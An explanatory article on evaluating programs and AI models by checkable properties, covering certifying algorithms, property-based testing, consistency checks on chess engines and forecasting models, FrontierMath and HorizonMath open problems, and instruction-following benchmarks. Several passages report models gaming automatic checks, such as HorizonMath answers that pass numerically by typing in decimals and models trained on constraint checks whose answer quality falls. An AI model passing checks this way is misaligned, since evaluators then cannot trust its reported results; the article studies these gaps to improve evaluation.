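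A bug in LEDA, a widely used software library, persuaded two of its developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, to adopt the method. In 1991 the library gained a program that decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Two years later a researcher sent them such a drawing of a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw that way. The algorithm was correct, but its implementation had a bug that took them some days to find. The next version returned a plan for the drawing if the answer was "yes" and, if it was "no", a part of the network that cannot be drawn without crossing lines.

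The proof behind a certificate may depend on a condition that is easy to overlook. McConnell and colleagues describe another certificate for shortest routes, which lists the distance of every place from s but not the routes. The checker confirms that s has distance 0, that no road gives a shorter way to any place than its stated distance, and that every other place's distance equals the stated distance of some place with a road to it plus the length of that road. This works if all roads have positive lengths. But suppose that a road of length 1 leads from s to u, and that roads of length 0 run between u and v in both directions. A program could then state a distance of 0 for all three places. The checker would accept this wrong answer, because the road from v accounts for the distance of u and the road from u accounts for that of v. McConnell and colleagues add numbers to the certificate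 that rule out this circularity. Requiring the route itself would also expose the error, because its length would be 1.

Certificates have other limits. The check wrongly rejects a correct answer if its certificate is faulty. The task statement also has to request the certificate, since the check shouldn't require something the task didn't ask for. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but some are slower than the ordinary program, and for many problems nobody has found one. The checker could also contain mistakes, though it is usually short enough to be formally proved correct. Rizkallah, in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, calls such proofs feasible and mentions earlier ones for checkers from LEDA.

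*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) describes a checker for a program that returns only its answer. The checker may run the program on other inputs that it chooses. It must accept with high probability if the program is correct on every input, and reject with high probability if the program is wrong on the input being checked. If the program is right on that input but wrong on some other, the checker may either accept or reject.

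One of their checkers tests programs that decide whether two networks have the same structure. Suppose a program reports that networks G and H differ in structure, not just in the labels on their points. The checker picks G or H at random, shuffles the labels of the chosen network, and runs the program to see whether it reports that the result has the same structure as G. If G and H do differ, a correct program will answer "yes" exactly when the checker picked G. If they don't, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either one, so the program's answer matches the checker's choice only half the time. A false report has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

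Blum and Kannan mention that extra output can make checking easier but, according to McConnell and colleagues, do not explore the idea. They also allow the checker to be a complicated program. A certificate is therefore the better choice for an evaluator if the problem has one, and repeated questioning can help if the system answers only "yes" or "no".

### How quickly each kind finds faults

Hughes compared several kinds of property by planting eight faults in his search tree, one at a time. Three were in the insert function, two in the delete function and three in the function that merges trees. Tests of the invariant missed five of the eight, including one that made the insert function discard the existing tree and return a new one with a single key. For each fault, at least one postcondition, one metamorphic relation and one comparison with the model caught it.

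He then measured how many random tests each property needed to reveal a fault it could detect. He left out one fault because it corrupted the test inputs, and repeated every search 1,000 times.

| Kind of property | Average number of tests needed | Lowest and highest averages for one property and one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition | 77 | 7.1 and 245 |
| Metamorphic relation | 56 | 2.4 and 714 |
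| Comparison with a model | 5.8 | 3.1 and 9.8 |

Comparison with the model did best partly because it checks the whole result. To find one fault in the merging function, the postcondition needed 50 tests on average and the comparison with the model needed 8.4, although the two properties are logically equivalent. The postcondition looks up one random key in the merged tree, so it often misses an error elsewhere, while the comparison with the model checks every key.

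Testing against the model also took less writing, with five properties instead of sixteen metamorphic relations. But Hughes tested only one small data structure, with faults he chose himself, and a sorted list is an unusually easy model to write. He recommends metamorphic relations where a model would be hard to write, or so similar to the program that both might contain the same fault.

### Generating the inputs

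A property test gets its inputs from a *generator*, code that draws them at random. If a fault shows on a fraction e of the inputs drawn, n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is 1%, the 100 tests that QuickCheck runs by default miss the fault 37% of the time, and it takes 299 tests to bring this below 5%. For small e, reaching that 5% level takes about 3/e tests.

Running enough tests becomes impractical when a fault is very rare. If a fault shows on one input in a million, it takes about three million tests to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. Hughes considers a fault that shows only when two numbers are equal. If the generator draws each number uniformly from all 64-bit integers, the two are equal in about one test in 18 billion billion. At a million tests per second, reducing the chance of missing this fault to 5% would take about 1.75 million years.

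Changing the generator helps far more than adding tests. QuickCheck tends to generate small integers, so two of them are equal in about 3.3% of cases, and 90 tests are enough to make an equal pair likely. When Hughes narrowed the range further, two integers were equal in 9.3% of cases, so 31 tests are enough.

The share e therefore depends on the generator as well as on the fault. If the generator places towns at random points and joins every pair with a straight road, the fault in the planner that prefers the fewest roads never shows, because the direct road is always the shortest route. If the generator instead joins three towns with three roads and draws each length independently and uniformly between 0 and 10 km, the direct road is longer than the detour in one map out of six. Seventeen tests would then miss the fault less than 5% of the time.

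A tester can find such gaps by measuring what the generator produces. Hughes measured a million random pairs of a key and a tree, and in 79% of them the tree did not contain the key. Most tests of his postcondition for insertion were therefore confirming that inserting one key doesn't add another. When he drew keys from a narrower range, the tree contained the key in 55% of the pairs.

The inputs also have to be valid. It is better to construct inputs that follow the rules than to generate them freely and discard the invalid ones, which wastes most of the tests when valid inputs are rare. Naziri and colleagues give an example from JAX, a library for building neural networks. One of its functions averages numbers over groups of devices, and every device has to belong to exactly one group. A random list of groups rarely satisfies this. The language model wrote a test that gives each device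 a random label and groups the devices that share a label, so the grouping is always valid.

A faulty generator can cause false rejects. One fault that Hughes planted made the insertion function store duplicate keys. His generator built its trees with that function, so it produced invalid trees, and the tests for deletion and merging failed although both functions were correct. He therefore recommends testing separately that every generated input is valid, and fixing any failure of that test before looking at the others.

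A random input that makes a property fail is often long and full of irrelevant detail, so testing tools *shrink* it. They try slightly simpler inputs, keep one that still fails, and repeat until none of the simpler inputs fail. Hughes demonstrates this with the false claim that reversing a list leaves it unchanged. Whatever list first exposes the error, QuickCheck nearly always reports [0, 1], because a counterexample needs two different numbers, and 0 and 1 are the smallest pair. For the planner that ignores lengths, shrinking could reduce a map of 50 towns to one of three, with a direct road of 3 km and a detour of two 1 km roads.

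Shrinking can also produce invalid inputs. Hughes's first version reduced a key from 1 to 0 in a tree that already contained a 0, creating a duplicate. On a map, removing roads could leave no route between the two places, so the planner would fail for an unrelated reason. The shrinking code needs the same validity test as the generator.

### How well language models write property tests

Language models can now write an entire property test, including the property and the generator. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues used their method, X-PBT, to run such tests on programs that had already passed ordinary unit tests, which compare outputs with expected answers for a few inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 had written the programs for MBPP+ and HumanEval, two collections of short programming exercises. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of these programs failed a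 generated property test. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a private set of tests still failed a property test.

Holloway and colleagues had different models write the tests in turn, and concluded that the failure rates did not come from models favouring their own programs. They also examined failures by hand and found that 26% exposed real faults in the benchmarks' reference solutions, which comparing outputs with those solutions could not have revealed. A failed property test can also mean that the property is wrong, so the failure rates are not simply the share of faulty programs.

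Example-based tests catch some faults that property tests miss. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 HumanEval exercises whose standard solutions were known to fail on unusual inputs. Each kind found the fault in 11 exercises, and together they found it in 13. The researchers removed wrong properties and wrong expected answers beforehand, so the result applies to tests that someone has already corrected. Sixteen exercises are too few to show which kind is better in general.

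The arithmetic of random testing suggests that the generator a model writes matters as much as the properties it writes. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PBT-Bench* by planting 365 faults in 40 Python libraries. They chose faults that generic random inputs almost never trigger and that the libraries' own tests do not catch. An agent had to read the documentation, work out how the library should behave, and write a generator that reached the rare cases. Many of these cases combine several conditions, such as a particular range of values and a particular order of operations. An agent got credit for a fault if one of its tests failed on the faulty library and passed once the fault was removed.

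When instructed to write property tests, eight models released between November 2025 and April 2026 found 42.1% to 83.4% of the faults. Claude Opus 4.8, which Jing and colleagues added later, found 81.2%. Compared with an open-ended request for a failing test, the property-test instructions changed the results by −8 to +42 percentage points, depending on the model. Opus 4.8 was able to write property tests, but its result under the open-ended request was low because it stopped after exposing a single fault.

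Different models missed different faults. The combined tests from all eight models under both sets of instructions reliably found 99.5% of the faults, so an evaluator can find considerably more by having more than one model write the tests. The percentages probably understate what models would find among ordinary faults, because Jing and colleagues discarded or redesigned problems in which both of their trial models had found everything. They also planted the faults, and their scoring rewards detection without penalizing additional tests that assert something false.

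Naziri and colleagues looked for unknown faults in real software by applying Agentic-PBT, the coding-agent tool of Maaz and colleagues, to ten programs, including databases, compilers and the software that runs language models. The documentation stated the property behind 78% of the tests, and 41% of the tests compared the output with another run or another implementation. The researchers filed 180 fault reports, of which 44 matched reports that others had filed independently. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, rejected three and not yet answered the other 68.

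Most of the faults were wrong results, which only a property about the result could expose. Specialized tools for generating inputs reached more of the code in the compilers and in the database PostgreSQL, but they mainly detect crashes. On the compilers, the best of these tools found 23 crashes and Agentic-PBT found four, with none in common. Naziri and colleagues suggest using a specialized tool to generate the inputs and a language model to supply the properties.

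They also found that a property can be clearly documented but still hard to test. Cronie, which runs commands at scheduled times, doesn't directly show how it has interpreted a line of its schedule, so one test had to exceed one of cronie's built-in limits to find out.

### How often generated properties are wrong

Early results were poor. Naziri and colleagues cite an evaluation of Proptest-AI, a tool that prompts a model to write property tests from the documentation of one function. In the best configuration, which used GPT-4, only 41.74% of the tests ran without error and passed. Some of the others may have found real faults, but the tested libraries included mature ones such as NumPy, so most of the failures were probably due to faulty tests.

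Agentic-PBT does better because the agent runs its tests and revises those that seem to have raised a false alarm. Maaz and colleagues used it with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 fault reports. They reviewed a random 50 from the 80% that a model had ranked highest, and judged 28 (56%) valid, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%. The rate for all 984 reports may be lower because the sample excluded the lowest-ranked fifth. Reports with a perfect score were valid more often (18 of 21).

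Even the reviewers often disagreed about which reports were valid. Their agreement before discussion was 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Whether a property is wrong can depend on what the developers intended, and the code may not show that. In one case, the agent tested whether `LookupDict`, a class in the Python package requests, behaved like an ordinary dictionary, because it was built on Python's dictionary type, `dict`. It did not, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was never meant to.

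A property can also seem obvious and still be wrong for the program. The agent tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and found that it sometimes did not for the older Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function gives the date in a different calendar system, but they agreed that the behaviour was confusing.

The prompt for Agentic-PBT already includes an instruction to test only explicit claims in the code, but the agent still produced both reports. Naziri and colleagues had three of their filed reports rejected, which looks much better, but they used newer models, chose which reports to file, and are still waiting for answers on half of them. An evaluator using generated properties should therefore require a source for each one, such as a sentence in the task statement or the documentation, and read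 that source before counting a failure against the system.

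## Testing when nobody knows the right answer

For some questions no document, expert or program can supply the right answer. No chess player can give the exact value of a complicated position, and nobody can look up who will win an election in 2028. Mathematicians have searched for certain objects for decades without finding them. An evaluator can still test a system on such questions, either by asking it several related questions and checking whether the answers could all be true together, or by asking it for an object that is hard to find but easy to check.

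### Answers that cannot all be right

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the first method a general form. A system f receives inputs x₁, x₂, … whose true answers exist but are unknown. The evaluator chooses a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the answers, such that whenever P holds for the inputs, Q must hold for the true answers. The system is consistent with this rule if, for all inputs,

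P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

Suppose P holds but Q fails for the system's outputs. If all the outputs were true, Q would hold, so at least one is wrong, though the evaluator can't tell which.

For example, a team cannot win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage. P is this connection between the two questions, and Q requires the probability of winning to be no higher than the probability of surviving the group stage. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage has made a mistake, whatever happens in the tournament. Such rules are metamorphic relations applied to questions whose answers the tester does not know.

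Fluri and colleagues first tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing about the game, so the rating should stay the same. It should also stay the same when the two sides' positions are swapped, or after a move that was the only legal one. The fourth rule is that the rating should stay nearly the same after the program's recommended move. Small differences are legitimate because the outcome becomes less uncertain as the game goes on.

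| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating differs by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. The program's record of wins would not have revealed such a mistake.

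Giving Leela eight times as much search per position reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also replaced the random positions with ones that an algorithm had repeatedly altered to make the contradiction larger. The share of positions with a difference above 0.75 rose from 0.01% to between 0.08% and 0.2%, although the share above 0.05 fell from 15% to about 9%. As with ordinary property tests, a low failure rate may only mean that the tester tried the wrong inputs.

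They then tested forecasts by the language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The table shows the share of tests in which a model broke a rule strongly, meaning by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
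| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows use different scales. For an event and its opposite, the measure is how far their total probability is from 1. For the last rule, it is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation. The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was worst at the last rule. But GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo much less on that rule than on the others, which supports Fluri and colleagues' suggestion that more complicated rules may keep exposing errors as models improve. Randomness explains little of the result, because when they asked the identical question four times, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as when they reworded it.

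In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, and then to versions of the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%) it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Fluri and colleagues reworded the fact that had most influenced each prediction. This changed half of the predictions of "no violation", but only 7% of the predictions of a violation. When they reworded a fact chosen at random, the model changed its prediction only if the original prediction had been close to 50%.

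A violation proves an error only if the rule is true. The laws of probability guarantee that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. The bail rule depends on a legal judgement that a worse record never counts in a suspect's favour, and the rewording rule depends on the new wording having the same meaning. Fluri and colleagues checked the rewordings by hand but accept that some may describe a slightly different event. They also warn that the method doesn't suit predictions that influence what they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, may lead its customers to withdraw their money.

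### Consistent and still wrong

Suppose the true chance of a dry summer is 70%, and an evaluator checks whether a forecaster's probabilities for a dry summer and for a summer that isn't dry add up to 100%. One forecaster gives 10% and 90%, and passes even though both numbers are wrong by 60 percentage points. Another gives 70% and 40%, and fails because the total is 110%, even though the first number is exactly right and the second is wrong by only 10 points. Every pair of the form p and 1 − p passes this check, so the evaluator can't learn anything about p from a pass.

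In practice, consistent forecasters might still tend to be more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, investigated this with ten rules and a measure based on betting. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a bettor can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee in a market whose prices start at the forecaster's probabilities and follow a logarithmic rule. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, it is

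V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This is zero when p + q = 1. For the pair 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for failing a test. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also has a sum 0.1 away from 1, but it gives about 0.057 because the measure penalizes errors more heavily near certainty.

They compared these violations with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. They tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and excluded forecasters that did worse than 0.25. Total violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. For the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), the correlations were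 0.92 and 0.71. For the rule about an event and its opposite, they were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent forecasters tended to be slightly less accurate.

These correlations are weak grounds for using consistency in place of accuracy. Better models tend to be better at both, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38, not much below the correlations for total violations. The best single correlation probably overstates how well that rule would work on other models, because it was the highest of ten and there were so few forecasters.

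A forecaster can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built one that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted the answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. Earlier, when Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the rule relating the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

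Always answering 50% is the simplest way to be consistent without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues mention three rules that this strategy passes, and checking their full list shows that it passes seven of the ten. It fails the rule for conditional probabilities because it answers 50% for both events happening together, when the rule requires 50% × 50%, or 25%. The three rules it fails are also the three whose violations, by the betting measure, correlated most closely with accuracy on the news questions. Evaluators should therefore include rules that this strategy breaks.

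The method's main advantage is speed. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 tests made from questions about events up to 2028, and evaluators can already use them to find contradictions in a forecaster's answers.

### Objects that are hard to find and easy to check

The second method can confirm that an answer is right. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Until August 2026, nobody had published one with 668 rows. There are 2 to the power of 446,224 ways to fill a table of that size, far too many to try. But a program can check a proposed table in seconds at most, by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) describes how the solution appeared on the social network X, in a post that was essentially just the table. Anyone could check it without knowing how its creators had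 found it.

This matrix was one of the targets in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research problems that Epoch AI launched in January 2026. The collection began with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July. Mathematicians propose the problems, and each problem has its own checking program. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four levels of importance, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough".

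One problem that Epoch rated a "Major Advance" is to find a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry. A polynomial's Galois group consists of the rearrangements of its roots that preserve every equation with rational coefficients that the roots satisfy. For z³ − 2, all six rearrangements of the three roots qualify. For z³ − 3z + 1, if r is a root then so is r² − 2, and only three of the six rearrangements preserve that relation.

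The problem requires a polynomial with 23 roots whose Galois group is the Mathieu group M23. This group contains 10,200,960 rearrangements of the roots, out of about 2.6 × 10²² possible. Almost all polynomials of that degree allow every rearrangement, so a random guess will almost never work. According to Epoch AI's launch announcement, *FrontierMath*, finding such a polynomial was beyond even optimized large-scale search, but checking one is quick.

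Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* requires the polynomial to have degree 23 and integer coefficients of fewer than 100 decimal digits, and the answer to be written in the syntax of Magma, a mathematical software package. A warm-up task asks for a polynomial for the related group M22, for which such polynomials are well known. The 100-digit limit only keeps the answer manageable for the checking program and is of no interest to mathematicians, so rejecting an otherwise correct polynomial for having longer coefficients would be a false reject.

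Some problems require a construction for every positive integer, and no program can check them all one by one. In one example from the launch, mathematicians want a general way to build networks of each size that avoid certain patterns of triangles. For problems like this, Epoch asks for an algorithm that takes an integer n and returns the construction for n. The checking program runs the algorithm on challenge integers that have no known construction and are too large for a search to find one.

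Success on these integers is strong evidence of a general method, because the algorithm can't have copied or searched for the results. How general the method must be to pass depends on which integers Epoch chose. Many constructions in this part of mathematics work only for primes or their powers. If all the challenge integers were prime, a method limited to primes would pass, so the set should include integers of several kinds.

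### The first solutions

In March 2026, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced the first AI solution. The problem came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to solve it. AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026) explains that the task was to find large hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join more than two points, that lack a certain partition property. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the solution by prompting GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch then found that three other configurations, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, could also solve it at least some of the time.

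Brian planned to publish the result, but in July Epoch removed the problem after deciding in hindsight that it was not notable enough. In early March, Epoch had removed another problem that also has an AI-generated solution, because no solution to it would have been publishable in its own right. The checking program can confirm that a solution is correct, but mathematicians still have to judge its importance.

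By 16 September 2026, Epoch AI had announced solutions to at least three problems: Brian's, the M23 polynomial and the Hadamard matrix. *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, by Huang, Jackson and colleagues, gives an explicit polynomial of degree 23. Epoch AI credited that solution to humans because one of the mathematicians had said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. It provisionally credited the Hadamard matrix to AI, although three people had worked on it with Claude. In September it added the label "human + AI" and applied it to several problems, so the number of AI solutions depends on how one counts joint work.

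Epoch doesn't give each model a percentage score. Once a solution is public, a later model could look it up, so Epoch retires the problem.

### When passing is evidence and not proof

Some of Epoch's checks accept strong numerical evidence. One type of task requires an algorithm to factor integers of a certain size within a time limit, which mathematicians believe is impossible without a general breakthrough. An algorithm that succeeds almost certainly uses something new, but the test doesn't prove that it will work on other integers. Epoch therefore has a mathematician confirm a solution before adding it to the main chart.

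HorizonMath relies on numerical evidence for most of its problems. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) collected 113 problems, including ten with known solutions for calibration. Some require an object with stated properties or one that beats a published record, as many of Epoch's problems do. The largest group requires an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate.

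One of these numbers comes from an integral in physics and is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed the formula

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits. HorizonMath normally requires agreement to 20 digits, or fewer if it has fewer reliable digits for comparison. Wang and colleagues describe formulas that pass as strong conjectures until someone proves them. For this one, they also give a derivation.

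Twenty matching digits are convincing for a short formula, but less so for one with many adjustable parts. For example, there are about 6 × 10²⁵ ways to multiply six known constants by whole numbers between −10,000 and 10,000 and add the results. Even if the totals were spread over a range 100,000 wide, several would match a given number to 20 decimal places by chance. Wang and colleagues discourage such fitting by printing at most five significant digits of the number in the prompt. But the prompt in the example above also includes the integral, so a system that can run code could calculate more digits.

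A system could also return the calculated number without a formula. The numerical comparison would accept it, even though the number was already known and the task was to find an exact formula for it. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to inspect each answer before the comparison. This filter rejects typed-in decimals, infinite series, numerical integration and other ways of computing the value without a formula.

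The filter greatly affects the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 10 of the 113 problems under the full rules. Another 50 of its answers matched numerically but broke the rules. Without the filter, its score would have been 53% instead of 9%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's would have been 45% instead of 7%.

Wang and colleagues warn that the filter may miss a subtle loophole or reject an unusual but legitimate formula. Their record-breaking and existence problems depend less on the filter because the checks test the object directly. For example, a model that types out a Hadamard matrix sign by sign has still produced what the task requires.

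Under the full rules, the best system, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, solved 13 problems. Seven were calibration problems, and the other six gave new results, three of which GPT-5.4 Pro had also found. Experts verified all six new results, of which four are formulas and two improve on published records.

### When nothing passes

A Latin square of order 10 is a 10-by-10 table in which each of ten symbols occurs once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 ordered pairs of symbols exactly once. One HorizonMath problem is to find three order-10 squares, each orthogonal to the other two, and nobody knows whether they exist. A short program can check any squares a model proposes. But if no such three squares exist, every model will fail, and a tester couldn't tell those failures from the failures of a model too weak to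 find squares that do exist.

This kind of check can verify an object that someone presents, but it cannot show that no such object exists. The earlier example of enemies at two tables had a certificate for each answer, but most open problems have no known certificate for a "no". Dan Romik, a mathematician on the editorial board for Open Problems, gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Because the hypothesis makes a claim about infinitely many numbers, a proof could not fit the format, but a disproof could, since one exception would be enough.

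Epoch combined rough guesses about each problem and concluded that very likely at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, of them have no solution that the checks could accept. The object a problem asks for may not exist, or it may be too large for the program to check. Epoch removed one problem in September because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. The assessment for M23 was far more optimistic, with a 95% to 99% chance that a solution exists.

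These estimates make it hard to interpret a failure. If a system had solved 35 of the 50 problems, nobody could say whether the other 15 were too difficult or impossible. Epoch excludes problems that mathematicians generally expect to have no solution, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. It keeps those that divide opinion, especially important ones.

A correct solution can also fail because of a fault in the checking program. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems after deciding that their checking programs would not detect correct solutions reliably enough. One asked for surfaces with many singular points. Epoch had changed its prompt in June because the program could not handle one method of describing the surface. The other asked for an algorithm that decides whether a single change at a crossing can undo a knot. Epoch had used this problem in its launch announcement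 as the example of a possible "Breakthrough". Epoch tests its programs on related problems with known solutions, but a new solution may take a form that none of the known solutions had.

### What checkable problems leave out

Requiring answers that a program can check also affects which problems get into these collections. Epoch's set leans towards combinatorics and number theory, and towards questions that ask for a concrete object, although Epoch would ideally have drawn a random sample of all unsolved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most unsolved problems call for a proof of a general statement, so their own benchmark requires proofs that a computer can check.

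AI systems may be unusually good at the problems that remain. A system that can test its own attempts has an advantage when testing is easy, and it may have trained on similar tasks. Epoch warned of this bias when it launched the collection, before any AI system had solved one of the problems. A solved problem is still a real result, but it is weak evidence of how well the same system would develop a theory or choose a question worth asking.

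A problem set fixed in advance shows what a system can do more clearly than a list of its successes. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company had posed about 4,000 problems and did not publish which ones the model failed to solve. Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with code that lets a computer check the logic. To check the rest, mathematicians will have to read the papers, many of which are over 100 pages long.

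## Checking text and agent tasks by constraints and end states

A program can test both of the conditions that define a Hadamard matrix. Nobody can define a good summary or a well-kept calendar so exactly, but requests for text or office work usually include some conditions that a program can test, such as a word limit or a file that must exist at the end.

### Text constraints that code can decide

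Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 25 types of instruction that a short program can check. These instructions concern length, format, language, capital letters, punctuation, and words that the text must contain or avoid. "Write with a funny tone" did not qualify, because readers can disagree about whether a text is funny. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each of which adds one to three of these instructions to an ordinary request.

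Even these simple checks can falsely reject a correct response. Suppose the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the sentence in bold, the added asterisks can prevent a program from finding the exact text. Zhou and colleagues therefore also calculate a loose score. The program checks the original response and the seven versions made by removing the formatting marks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these, and accepts the response if any of the eight passes.

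The loose score has its own errors. If a prompt forbids commas, the loose check still accepts a response that opens with "Sure, here it is:" as long as the rest has no commas. Zhou and colleagues expected such false accepts and use the loose score only alongside the strict one. The choice made little difference for GPT-4 in 2023, which followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one.

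A more serious weakness is that the program checks whether the output meets the constraints, but not whether it fulfills the request. Suppose a landlord asks a model to write a notice telling the tenants that they will have no water from nine to noon on Friday because a plumber will be replacing the main valve. The notice must have exactly three bullet points, use the word "water" at least three times and contain no commas.

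One model writes these three points: "On Friday a plumber will replace the main valve, so the water will be off from nine to noon", "Please store some water the evening before" and "Afterwards run the tap until the water is clear". Another writes "Water is water", "Water is wet" and "Friday is a day".

| Constraint | What the program does | First notice | Second notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three bullet points | Counts the lines that begin with a bullet | Pass | Pass |
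| "Water" at least three times | Counts the word, ignoring capitals | Pass | Pass |
| No commas | Searches for a comma | Fail | Pass |

The second notice gets full marks but is useless. The landlord could also require the words "valve", "nine" and "noon", but a notice that only listed those words would pass too.

### What new constraints revealed

By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that the models had become good at IFEval's 25 types of instruction but not at following instructions in general. They built a new benchmark, IFBench, by writing 58 new types and attaching them to 300 previously unpublished requests from real conversations. One new instruction requires two statements for every question, and another requires every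 Nth word to be in French. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

The drop alone doesn't prove overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints. One of their training experiments is better evidence. They trained a model on IFEval's types of instruction but with different numbers, for example a limit of 20 to 40 sentences where the test uses 1 to 20. This model consistently did worse on IFEval than a model trained on the same numbers as the test. If training had taught the model to count sentences, the range should have made little difference.

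Scores on IFBench have since risen. The best score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, which covers current models, is 83.3%, by Grok 4.3. But the 58 constraints and the code that checks them have been public since 2025. Developers may have trained on them, so a high score is weaker evidence of generalization than it was at first.

The ranking also differs from rankings of general ability. *Why Artificial Analysis uses Ai2's IFBench instruction-following eval* (May 2026), published by Ai2, the institute behind the benchmark, reports scores of 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and between 54.3% and 58.6% for three Claude models. Yet one of these, Claude Opus 4.7, was only three points behind GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' general index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that developers concentrate on coding and tool use, which does little to improve instruction following.

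A model's score may also depend on whether it prioritises the constraint or the task. If someone requests a tiramisu recipe that never uses a word twice, a model has to sacrifice either the recipe or the rule. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models settle such conflicts differently, and that Qwen2.5-72B tended to favour the rule. They removed samples in which a model could satisfy only one of the two, but milder conflicts remain, and a model that breaks the constraint to write a better answer loses the point.

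Training a model on the checks can make it better at meeting constraints but worse at answering well overall. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded a version of the open model Tülu for meeting constraints, and its score rose from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench and from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

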